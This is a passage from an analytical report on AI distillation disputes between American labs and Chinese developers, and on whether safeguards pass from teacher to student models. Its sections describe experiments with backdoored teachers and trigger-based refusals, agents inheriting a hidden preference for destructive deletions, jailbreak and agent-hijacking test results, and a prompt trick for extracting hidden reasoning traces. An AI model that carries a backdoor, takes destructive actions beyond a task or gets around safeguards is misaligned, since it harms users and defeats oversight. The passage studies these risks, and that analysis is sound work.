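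The proposal assumes a reliable detector, which Ngo and Chattopadhyay did not build or test. They did measure the effect of missed queries. Student models lost much accuracy only when at least 75% of their training text was altered, and at 50% or less they did about as well as with unaltered text. A provider therefore can't limit the harm to honest customers by altering only a small share of a suspect account's replies.

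Even an accurate detector could flag mostly honest accounts, because few accounts belong to distillers. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider has 10,000 high-volume accounts, 50 of which are collecting outputs for a rival. A detector that catches 90% of those 50 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 45 distillers and about 100 honest customers. Ngo and Chattopadhyay leave the real harm from false positives to future work.

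Customers whose traffic resembles distillation are the most likely to be harmed. A large company may send thousands of similar requests a day to process documents. Evaluators send long series of difficult questions about one skill, often automatically, much like the pattern Anthropic says it uses to recognise distillation campaigns. If a provider secretly degraded its answers to an evaluator testing for dangerous abilities, the evaluator could report that the model was safer than the version other customers use. The provider could exempt known evaluators, but they would then have to identify themselves, and no one could check the model unannounced.

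Secrecy also removes the usual way of correcting mistakes. A customer whose account is blocked can appeal, but one who gets worse answers may assume the model is poor, or may act on the answers without noticing the problem. Better concealment makes this worse. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) proposes changing only a few influential parts of a trace so that a distiller is less likely to detect the change, but an honest customer would also be less likely to detect it.

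Libon and colleagues report that leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, contained a mechanism that silently adds fabricated tool definitions to the model's instructions. Customers therefore can't assume that they know everything a provider does to an exchange, although this mechanism is different from giving suspected distillers worse answers.

The benefit of secrecy may also be short-lived. A careful distiller can train a small student on a sample of the text before buying more, and would see that the student had not improved. Most honest customers have no reason to run such a test, so they could keep receiving degraded answers long after the distiller had stopped buying.

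## Experiments on whether safeguards and hidden traits pass to the student

AI companies often warn that a distilled model keeps its teacher's abilities but loses its safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude and wrote that such models "are unlikely to retain those safeguards". On the same day, the Frontier Model Forum warned that distilled models learn "little, if any, of the safety training of their source models". Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, repeated the claim to Congress in *The AI Security Landscape*.

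Neither Anthropic's post nor the Forum's brief reports a test of whether safeguards pass to the student. Anthropic describes who sent the prompts and which skills they targeted, but not how often the resulting models refused harmful requests. The two sources are also not independent, since Anthropic is one of the Forum's six member companies.

### What a student can learn about a safeguard

The filters that check a closed model's prompts and replies do not pass to a student, because they are separate programs on the provider's servers. Whoever runs the student has to build new ones.

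The closed model's refusals are text, so a student can learn them, but only if the distiller collects them. The alleged campaigns against Claude mostly targeted programming, tool use and reasoning, and Claude rarely has a reason to refuse such requests. When it refuses, the reply contains no solution, so a distiller that keeps only correct solutions will discard it.

A distiller who wanted the refusals could buy ten thousand of them for $10 at the price in the invented run above, assuming 100 tokens per refusal, or a million tokens in total. The main obstacle would be that the provider might close an account that sent thousands of harmful requests.

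An experiment with AI agents supports the idea that students learn caution when their training text contains it. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, trained a teacher to prefer reversible actions, such as archiving a file, over deletion. On tasks that called for deletion, its student chose the reversible action 82.7% of the time, compared with 1.0% before distillation. The student's training text could include reversible actions, so it may have learned the preference by ordinary imitation.

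*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) tested the opposite case, in which the text contains no refusals. The researchers gave the teachers a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. With the trigger, the teachers refused 98.5% to 100% of requests. The students trained on the teachers' replies to ordinary questions, or on number sequences the teachers wrote. Given the trigger, the students refused 1.72% of requests, slightly less than the 2.19% before distillation.

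Students trained on the teacher's token probabilities did inherit the backdoor, with refusal rates of 20% on average and 85.5% in the strongest case. The probabilities apparently contained traces of the behaviour that a single sampled reply did not. Most API customers can't see these probabilities, so for them the result for sampled text is the relevant one.

Like such a backdoor, an ordinary safeguard takes effect only on certain kinds of request, so a student that sees only harmless requests and helpful answers has little from which to learn when to refuse. But a model may already recognise requests for malware from its pretraining, so a few examples might teach it to refuse them, whereas it has no prior associations with a trigger such as "BadMagic".

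### Safety tests of Chinese open-weight models

Several models from developers accused of distillation have done badly in safety tests. In early 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek's R1, which blocked none. OpenAI's o1-preview gave harmful answers 26% of the time, according to Fortune (2025).

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested a later version of DeepSeek's R1 in September 2025. CAISI reports that the model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models. Agents running on the DeepSeek model were also about 12 times as likely as those running on American models to obey malicious instructions outsiders had planted in their work. The four American models in the evaluation were GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss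 and Claude Opus 4.

TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the models from their weights rather than through the developers' APIs. This can't be true of GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights are secret. CAISI therefore probably tested DeepSeek's models without any filters outside the model itself, while the closed American models may have had some.

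A newer Chinese model did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this open-weight model refused most of 30 overtly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. None of 31 public attacks hijacked an agent running on it.

However, GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of ten multi-step tasks that required it to develop a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. The tasks did not state a malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. The American models had outer filters on and the Chinese models had none, so these results don't show how much of the difference comes from the models' own training.

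The tests also do not show that distillation caused the weak safeguards. Showing that would require training the same student with and without a closed model's outputs and comparing the refusals. A developer that did little safety training would produce a compliant model even without distillation. Z.ai was not among the three developers that Anthropic accused of distillation in February 2026, yet its GLM-5.2 also helped with exploits. The tests do establish that some capable open-weight models have weaker safeguards than closed ones, and that prompts can reveal this without changing the weights.

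### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A student can also pick up a trait that no reader would notice in its training text. Cloud, Le and colleagues called this "subliminal learning" in 2025. In their experiments, teachers with a certain preference wrote sequences of numbers, and students trained on those numbers picked up the same preference. Filtering the data did not prevent this, but the effect appeared mainly when teacher and student started from the same pretrained base model.

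A short calculation shows why this matters. Let θ₀ be the weights that both models start with, and θ₀ + δ the teacher's weights after fine-tuning has given it the trait. Let *J* describe how the outputs for the training prompts change when the weights change slightly. If δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about *J*δ. One training step that reduces the square of this difference changes the student's weights by

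η*J*ᵀ*J*δ,

where η sets the size of the step. The overlap between this change and δ is η‖*J*δ‖², which is never negative. Training on any prompts at all therefore tends to move the student's weights in the direction that gave the teacher its trait, even if the prompts have nothing to do with it. With sampled text, this holds on average over many samples.

The argument fails if the student starts from different weights, because the student can then match the teacher's outputs through quite different changes, and δ has no particular meaning for its network. Even with shared starting weights, a small step in the right direction doesn't guarantee that the trait will appear.

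Mansurov and colleagues found that knowledge of a test can pass to a student this way too. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on training questions from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, and had it write number sequences. A smaller Qwen model trained on the numbers improved from 50.0% to 56.3% on the test. When the teacher had not trained on ARC, the student scored 47.4%.

A similar experiment with the harder GPQA questions gives weaker evidence. The same small student scored 29.8% after training on numbers from the teacher that had seen the questions and 28.3% after training on numbers from one that had not, a difference of three questions out of 198. All the students started close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the researchers ran most of these experiments only once.

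### An agent that prefers to delete

Dang and colleagues tested whether a dangerous habit can pass between agents. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 150 tasks that called for deletion, such as removing a spam account. This teacher model then wrote 400 short plans for harmless jobs, such as recording the result of a test. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "remove", "purge" or "wipe", and trained student models on the rest.

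The researchers tested the students on 100 ambiguous tasks where deleting something and taking a milder action were both reasonable, such as deciding what to do about a suspicious file. The table shows how often the first substantive action was destructive. Each pair of models had three training runs with different random seeds.

| Teacher | Student | Before distillation | Average after | Three runs |
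|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Llama 8B | 1.2% | 35.5% | 59.8%, 8.8%, 37.8% |
| Llama 8B | Llama 3B | 3.6% | 16.6% | 28.0%, 21.8%, 0.0% |
| Llama 3B | Llama 3B | 3.6% | 10.7% | 16.0%, 2.2%, 14.0% |
| Llama 3B | Llama 8B | 1.2% | 16.0% | 22.6%, 5.2%, 20.2% |
| Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | 16.2% | 25.5% | 35.4%, 3.6%, 37.4% |

Some of the increase does not come from the teacher's preference. When the teacher had trained on random harmless tasks, its Llama 8B student still chose a destructive action first 16.4% of the time. When the teacher had trained on the original 150 tasks with reversible actions in place of deletion, the student did so 6.9% of the time. Fine-tuning on short plans apparently makes a student commit to an action immediately, and that action is sometimes destructive.

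The researchers therefore ran a test with up to eight steps, in which agents could investigate before acting and their actions took effect. The biased teacher's 8B student destroyed something in 33.9% of attempts, compared with 6.4% for the original model and 11.2% for the student whose teacher was trained on reversible actions. On tasks that explicitly forbade destruction, it mostly obeyed, and nearly all the students acted destructively at most 3% of the time.

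The size of the effect is very uncertain, with results ranging from 8.8% to 59.8%. A second language model checked the filtered data for hints of deletion and removed one plan out of 1,200. Retraining without that plan raised the weakest run from 8.8% to 27.8%. Removing one plan should not matter much, so most of the increase is probably due to chance.

The filter may have passed on some information about the teacher. It discarded 84% of the plans in the run with the strongest effect and 39% in the run with the weakest. The remaining plans were for tasks on which this teacher had not chosen to delete anything, so the selection of tasks reflected its habits even though each plan looked harmless. But Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion weights also inherited the preference, although the filter kept most of their training data. Dang and colleagues could not find what carried the trait, and suggest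 that there may be nothing in the text that carries it if training moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

Dang and colleagues trained another teacher to be destructive only after a trigger phrase. Its students did not inherit the behaviour, possibly because the teacher had learned it less strongly than the general preference. Still, the result agrees with Mansurov and colleagues' findings on backdoors. Unlike a general habit, a rule for rare situations leaves most of a model's text unchanged.

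### Students from another model family

In the disputes over API distillation, the student is usually not from the same model family as its alleged teacher. DeepSeek and Moonshot train their own base models, which share no weights with Claude or GPT. Mansurov and colleagues tested only students from the teacher's own family, so their results provide little evidence about such cases.

Dang and colleagues tested one unrelated pair, a Llama teacher and a Qwen student. The student's rate of destructive first actions rose by an average of 9.3 points, but in one of the three runs it fell far below the starting level. The increase may have nothing to do with the teacher's bias, because training on a harmless teacher's plans had raised a Llama student's rate by 15.2 points, and there was no such control for Qwen.

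In another test, the Llama teacher had learned to use one particular command, chmod, whenever it had to change a file's permissions. The Qwen student's plans used this command first in 45% of cases, up from 0%. This is the better evidence that a hidden habit can pass between model families, but the test had only 20 tasks and again no control for Qwen.

Hidden traits are therefore a more serious concern when a company distils its own large model into a smaller one, or when someone improves an open-weight model with text from a related model. When the teacher and student are unrelated, the student will mostly learn what the text shows, which can still include the teacher's mistakes, opinions and style.

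### What the student's developer decides

A developer can use a teacher model to add its own restrictions to a student. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude write acceptable alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train DeepSeek's models to steer away from censored topics. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English. Moonshot evidently chose what the model should avoid, regardless of the text used to train it.

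The teacher's safeguards can also limit which abilities the student acquires. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, attempted exploits and network attacks without being stopped by its safeguards, but was not very good at them. It never gained full control of a target in 41 exploit tasks, while the strongest closed models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

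The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is weaker at offensive hacking. Claude's filters block most answers on the subject, so a student trained on Claude's outputs would see few of them. The evaluators had switched off the American models' outer filters, so they measured abilities that an ordinary customer could not have sampled. K3 could also have been weaker because Moonshot did less of its own training on such tasks. Refusals do not fully prevent harmful abilities from spreading, since research in 2026 found that even the harmless outputs of a safeguarded model can make a student more capable at harmful tasks.

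K3's weakness did not last. Three months later Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, after much more training, and said it had removed material about cyberattacks from that training to limit misuse. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
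| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of its 57-point improvement over K3. Most of the hacking ability apparently came from general skill at programming and long tasks, which Moonshot wanted to keep. A developer that leaves out only openly dangerous material can therefore still release a model much more dangerous than its last one.

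## The dispute between OpenAI and DeepSeek

Since January 2025, OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training its models on the outputs of OpenAI's models. The accusation contains three claims that need different evidence: that DeepSeek's staff collected the outputs, that DeepSeek trained on them, and that this training accounts for much of its models' ability.

### The first accusations

In 2024, Microsoft security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. The public accounts don't specify how much data was taken, describe the prompts or explain how the researchers connected these people with DeepSeek.

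DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model, in December 2024. The model sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT, and rumours of distillation began that month, Fortune (2025) reports. The rumours grew in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3's pretrained base. OpenAI and its partner Microsoft then began investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained data without authorisation, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times. OpenAI said publicly that it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek might have distilled its models.

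David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI declined to give Fortune details of its evidence.

In an April 2025 report on DeepSeek, the House of Representatives' select committee on China found it "highly likely that DeepSeek used unlawful model distillation techniques" to create R1 (quoted in Mahmood, 2026, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*). Mahmood, who works at the America First Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, told the same committee a year later that independent reporting had corroborated this. But the two articles Mahmood cites are about OpenAI's investigation and Sacks's statement, so they repeat the accusation without independently confirming it.

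The word "unlawful" is also doubtful. Just Security favours sanctions against DeepSeek but says that whether a model's outputs can be trade secrets is a novel legal question. It also reports that in May 2025 Benjamin Jensen, of the think tank CSIS, asked Congress for a new law against intentional distillation that breaks a provider's terms. As noted above, evading access controls is more likely to be illegal than training on the outputs.

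### OpenAI's memo of February 2026

OpenAI gave its first detailed account on 12 February 2026, in a memo to the same House committee. It accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American companies' work. According to Reuters (Seetharaman and Arámburo), DeepSeek's alleged aim was to replicate leading American models and use them for its own training.

According to the Taipei Times, an internal review at OpenAI suggested that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers. A router passes on requests from many customers, so the provider may see only the router's account and not who sent each request. OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to obtain outputs automatically, and described networks of unauthorised resellers.

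OpenAI is well placed to observe such activity because it has the account records and the text of every request. The use of routers is the most suspicious detail, since customers normally write code to get outputs from an API. That code would normally be on DeepSeek's computers, so OpenAI may have inferred its existence from the pattern of requests, or it may have seen the code somewhere. Published accounts of the memo don't specify which. They also give no number of accounts or exchanges, whereas Anthropic later that month alleged 150,000 exchanges between DeepSeek and Claude.

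The purpose of the requests has to be inferred, though sometimes this can be done fairly safely. Mahmood reports that, according to OpenAI, distillers now also use its models to filter training data and to imitate human feedback. The purpose of a request to grade another model's answer is easier to infer than that of an ordinary mathematics question. But OpenAI was describing Chinese developers in general, and Mahmood doesn't report which of these uses OpenAI had traced to DeepSeek.

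Some later descriptions go beyond what Bloomberg reported. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from another Washington think tank, mentions "potential efforts" to override ChatGPT's safety features on chemical and biological weapons. In Bloomberg's account, OpenAI warned more generally that safeguards often disappear when someone copies a model's capabilities.

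The memo is also mostly about a later period than the original dispute. OpenAI described continuing activity that it said DeepSeek was using to train R1's successor. Even if the memo is accurate in every detail, it doesn't show what DeepSeek trained on before January 2025. John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chair, nevertheless said that DeepSeek had "ripped off OpenAI" from the start. OpenAI declined to comment on the memo, and DeepSeek did not immediately respond to reporters, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*.

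### The American agencies' advisory

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, also made the accusation in an advisory. They state as fact that DeepSeek has run an organised campaign since at least late 2024 to generate training data for its models, including R1. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the advisory the government's most detailed public account of the subject.

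The agencies' passage on DeepSeek gives no count of accounts or tokens and no sample of the data. The agencies may have intelligence that they can't publish, but without it, readers have to take the attribution on trust. The passage does list twelve closed models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. The table groups them by release date.

| Released | Alleged teachers |
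|---|---|
| Before R1 | GPT-4, GPT-4o, possibly "GPT-4 Mini" |
| February to May 2025 | Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, probably "GPT-4 Nano" |
| July to September 2025 | Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

At most three of the twelve could have contributed to the original R1 or V3. The others may have contributed to the updated versions of both models that DeepSeek released during 2025. FDD mentions that some developers suspected DeepSeek had trained the updated R1 on Gemini's outputs, which would fit the list. But GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September, after the period the agencies give, so either the dates or the list must be partly wrong.

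o1 is not on the list, and neither is any other model from OpenAI's o-series. Yet o1 was the reasoning model that R1 rivalled, and the suspicion in January 2025 was largely that DeepSeek had copied it. The skills that the agencies list don't fit that suspicion well either. They include legal work, question answering, agent functions, and creative and occupational writing, but not mathematics or competitive programming, although the agencies say elsewhere that DeepSeek targeted reasoning. If the list is roughly right, DeepSeek used closed models mainly to make a better general assistant.

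### DeepSeek's account

DeepSeek has answered mainly through its technical papers, and each of its denials covers only part of the training.

The enlarged version of *DeepSeek-R1* from January 2026 states that V3-Base was pretrained only on ordinary web pages and e-books. DeepSeek admits that some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, but it specifically denies deliberately including synthetic data from OpenAI in the "cooldown", the last phase of pretraining.

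The denial does not cover V3's supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on V3 describes about 1.5 million examples for that stage. An internal version of R1 generated the reasoning examples. DeepSeek's older model V2.5 generated the others, such as creative writing and simple questions, and human annotators checked them. If this is accurate, OpenAI's outputs were not a direct source of the examples, but the description does not establish what V2.5 was trained on.

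DeepSeek has changed its description of how it prepared R1 for RL. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes an earlier version of the R1 paper, which lists several ways of making the first few thousand reasoning examples. One was "directly prompting models to generate detailed answers with reflection and verification". DeepSeek did not name the models, so a reader could suspect that they included OpenAI's. The 2026 version of the paper names only two models for this step, DeepSeek's own R1-Zero and V3.

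Mahmood cites the 2026 version for the claim that DeepSeek "likely used a few accounts to create a few thousand data samples". The paper describes thousands of examples but attributes them to DeepSeek's own models. Its description of how DeepSeek made them doesn't mention accounts with another company, so the paper isn't an admission that DeepSeek used any.

DeepSeek's most direct denial came during peer review at the journal *Nature*, which published the R1 paper in September 2025. DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said the rebuttal was as convincing as any publication could offer. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who refereed the paper, could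 not be completely sure, but thought copying was not needed to explain R1, given other laboratories' replications.

The referees had no published training data to check. Stanford CRFM credited DeepSeek for explaining how it had used models to generate data, but not for disclosing how it had acquired its data overall, partly because the company's account of the steps from V3 to R1 was incomplete. The denial covers only reasoning examples, but DeepSeek also trained R1 on about 200,000 other examples.

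The papers don't contradict what Microsoft and OpenAI say they saw. DeepSeek's employees could have collected outputs to compare their models with a competitor's, or for experiments that the company later abandoned. But the papers don't explain why employees would use routers to hide their access if they only wanted to run such comparisons.

### Which outputs could have helped

OpenAI had been selling access to o1 for about four months when R1 appeared, but it hid the model's reasoning traces and showed customers only the final answers with a short explanation. DeepSeek could have used these outputs to check problems without a known solution, grade R1's attempts, or reconstruct plausible reasoning from the answers. But the outputs did not include the kind of traces that made DeepSeek's own distilled models so strong.

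DeepSeek also had little need for o1 to check answers. *DeepSeek-R1* lists 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems for R1's reinforcement learning, each with a reference answer or a set of tests. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs, for which a strong outside grader would have been most useful, because a program can't easily judge them.

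The scores from successive stages of training are better evidence. The model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the few thousand starting examples did much worse on AIME than R1-Zero, which was trained without them. The examples were therefore not the source of R1's mathematical ability, whoever wrote them. This conclusion depends on DeepSeek having described R1-Zero honestly, but the replications Tunstall mentions make its description more credible.

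OpenAI's outputs would have been more useful for training V3. The obvious teacher was GPT-4o, which had no long hidden reasoning trace, so customers saw nearly everything useful for fine-tuning. Its outputs are good for teaching a model to behave as an assistant, which covers most of the skills on the agencies' list.

V3 could then have passed what it had learned on to R1, because it helped write and grade R1's training data. V3 also compared pairs of replies, judging each pair four times, and DeepSeek used 66,000 of these pairs to train the model that rewarded R1 for being helpful. If V3 had learned some of its preferences from GPT-4o, R1 would have trained on them indirectly, and DeepSeek's statement to the referees would still be true.

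The benefit would probably have been greater in conversation than in mathematics. During the last stage of RL, which included the helpfulness rewards, R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well people would like a model's replies, rose from 62.1 to 87.6, while its score on the AIME mathematics test rose only from 78.1 to 79.8. DeepSeek added the helpfulness rewards near the end of that stage, alongside other training, so they may not explain the whole increase on AlpacaEval.

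OpenAI's text could have helped R1's reasoning more by improving its base model, V3-Base. RL needs a base model that already solves some of the problems, and V3-Base was better at them than GPT-4o, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. The OpenAI answers in V3-Base's web data may have contributed to that. But any developer that trained on recent web pages would have had some of the same benefit without running a distillation campaign.

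### The $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek's low costs drew much more attention to the dispute. Its technical report on V3 put the cost of the final training run at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per hour per Nvidia H800 chip.

| Stage | Chip hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| SFT and RL | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
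| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek stated that its figure of about $5.6 million for training V3 left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries and the price DeepSeek paid for its chips. Scientific American reports that R1 cost another $294,000, which brings the total for the two models to about $5.9 million. Comparing that total with an American company's whole research budget is misleading, but DeepSeek did not make that comparison in its table of training costs.

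The chip hours are plausible. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six arithmetic operations per active weight per token. V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it needed about

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Spread over 2.664 million chip hours, this is about 340 trillion operations per second per chip, roughly a third of an H800's maximum at 16-bit precision, which is ordinary for a large training run. Anyone can check the number of weights because V3 is public, but the number of tokens is DeepSeek's own figure.

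The NSA, CISA and FBI call the $5.6 million figure misleading for a different reason. They say it omits the "true cost" of data that DeepSeek acquired through distillation. If they mean the fees DeepSeek paid for the data, the omission is trivial. Suppose a closed model wrote all 1.5 million of V3's fine-tuning examples, at 1,000 tokens each, and DeepSeek bought four replies for every one it kept. At $10 per million tokens, those six billion tokens would have cost $60,000, about 1% of the published total.

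The agencies' objection is stronger if it is about what DeepSeek would have spent to make equally good data itself. Paying human experts $10 per example would have cost $15 million, almost three times the published total. But DeepSeek says that its own models wrote most of the data, which would have been cheap. The objection therefore depends on DeepSeek having used OpenAI's outputs, and can't be evidence that DeepSeek used them.

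The distillation allegations don't contradict DeepSeek's low reported costs and modest hardware, although FDD argues that they do. About 96% of the reported cost was for pretraining. The agencies write that six Chinese companies took "billions of tokens" from American models, but even 100 billion tokens would be only 0.7% of the text V3 trained on. Distillation could have made V3 a better model for the same money, but it would not have changed the number of chip hours the run took.

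### Collection, use and effect

People working for DeepSeek probably collected a substantial amount of OpenAI's output, and some of them probably tried to hide it. Microsoft, OpenAI and the agencies have all reported this, and DeepSeek's published explanations discuss training data but not accounts. However, the three reports may not be independent, because Microsoft and OpenAI investigated together and the agencies may have relied partly on what companies told them.

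Whether DeepSeek trained on the outputs is less certain. It plausibly did so for V3 and the later updates, since a company has little reason to secretly gather such text unless it plans to use it. For the original R1, there is no public evidence of direct use beyond the accusers' claims, and DeepSeek has given a specific account of a method that works without the outputs.

OpenAI could make its case much stronger without DeepSeek's cooperation, because V3's weights are public. It could give an independent examiner the replies it sent to the suspect accounts, along with similar replies it never sent to anyone. If V3 was trained on the first set, it should on average assign those replies a higher probability than the others. Such tests are often inconclusive, especially when a model has seen each text only once or twice, or when the developer has rewritten it. But they would at least address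 whether DeepSeek trained V3 on the replies, which records of accounts and traffic can't do.

Even evidence that DeepSeek trained on OpenAI's outputs would not show how much those outputs contributed to its models' abilities. R1-Zero's results suggest that R1's mathematical ability did not depend much on them. There is no comparable experiment for V3's abilities as an assistant, because DeepSeek has not published a version of V3 trained on data known to be free of OpenAI's outputs.

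## Other campaigns reported by companies, agencies and journalists

Eleven days after OpenAI sent Congress its memo about DeepSeek, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and published figures for each. Earlier that month, Google had described attempts to copy Gemini. The White House, three security agencies and Reuters later gave their own accounts.

### Anthropic's accusations

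The table gives Anthropic's claims from February 2026. Metadata are the technical details that accompany each request.

| Developer | Exchanges | Skills sought | Main grounds for naming the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions | Metadata led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, programming, data analysis, operating a computer, vision | Metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
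| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming agents, tool use | Metadata and infrastructure; timing matched its product plans |

Anthropic also compared internet addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It expressed "high confidence" in all three attributions, but outsiders can't check them because it published none of the underlying data.

DeepSeek's share of the exchanges was under 1%, but some of its alleged requests had an unusually clear purpose. Some asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which gives a distiller a substitute for the hidden reasoning trace. Others asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria, as a reward model does in RL. The number of exchanges limits how much these requests could have helped. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts during RL, so even if Claude had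 graded one attempt in each of the 150,000 exchanges, it would have covered only 3% of such a run.

The evidence of training is stronger for MiniMax. Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was working on, and could compare the traffic with the company's public plans. The traffic matched MiniMax's own release, which suggests that the outputs went into training. MiniMax also moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release, but this is weak evidence on its own because ordinary customers switch to new models too.

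Some of the 13 million exchanges may still have been ordinary use. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so a Chinese programmer who only wants help with code also has to go through a reseller. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, MiniMax used Claude Code for its own software development. A programming agent sends a new request after almost every step. If 300 programmers each gave it 20 tasks a day, and each task took 50 requests, they would generate 13 million requests in about 43 working days. Anthropic says the campaigns' prompts were much more repetitive and concentrated than normal use, so everyday programming can't explain all the exchanges. But Anthropic doesn't say how many of them fit that pattern.

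The total of 24,000 accounts is hard to interpret for a similar reason. A single reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, while Moonshot used hundreds of accounts. The total may reflect the size of the reselling business more than the number of accounts the three developers controlled.

eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports a larger accusation, which Anthropic made in a letter sent on 10 June to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, ahead of a hearing on AI. Anthropic alleged that people linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory used almost 25,000 accounts to hold more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that Anthropic called this the largest known attack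 of its kind on the company. Anthropic also warned that distillation would help China reach the abilities of Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most advanced models.

28.8 million exchanges over 45 days is about 640,000 a day, but only 26 a day for each account. Many honest customers send more than that, so a provider can't find such a campaign by looking for heavy use of single accounts and has to show that thousands of accounts were acting together.

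Anthropic has an interest in how people interpret these figures. In its February post, it argues that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it has long supported. It also says that Chinese developers' advances "depend in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models, but its records can't establish this. Osmonbekov (2026), writing in Fortune about the Alibaba letter, connects the dispute to Anthropic's planned stock market listing and to whether a frontier company can defend its lead. The accusation could help Anthropic explain to investors why cheaper rivals are catching up, but it also shows them that Anthropic's lead is hard to protect.

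### Google's account

Google published its findings on 12 February 2026, the same day as OpenAI's memo. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes frequent attempts by private companies and researchers around the world to extract Gemini's abilities. The report names none of them and does not single out China. During 2025, Google saw no direct attacks on its frontier models by the government-backed hacking groups it tracks.

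The one campaign Google describes in detail involved more than 100,000 prompts, about 0.3% of the number Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. The prompts included an instruction to keep the reasoning in the user's language, apparently meant to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning instead of the usual summary. Google inferred from the breadth of the questions that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. It says its systems detected the attempt in real time and protected the reasoning traces.

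The inference is plausible, but the variety of the prompts alone wouldn't support it. A researcher who translated a test of 5,000 questions into 20 languages would also send 100,000 varied prompts. The attempt to extract the hidden reasoning is better evidence, though a researcher might want to see that reasoning too.

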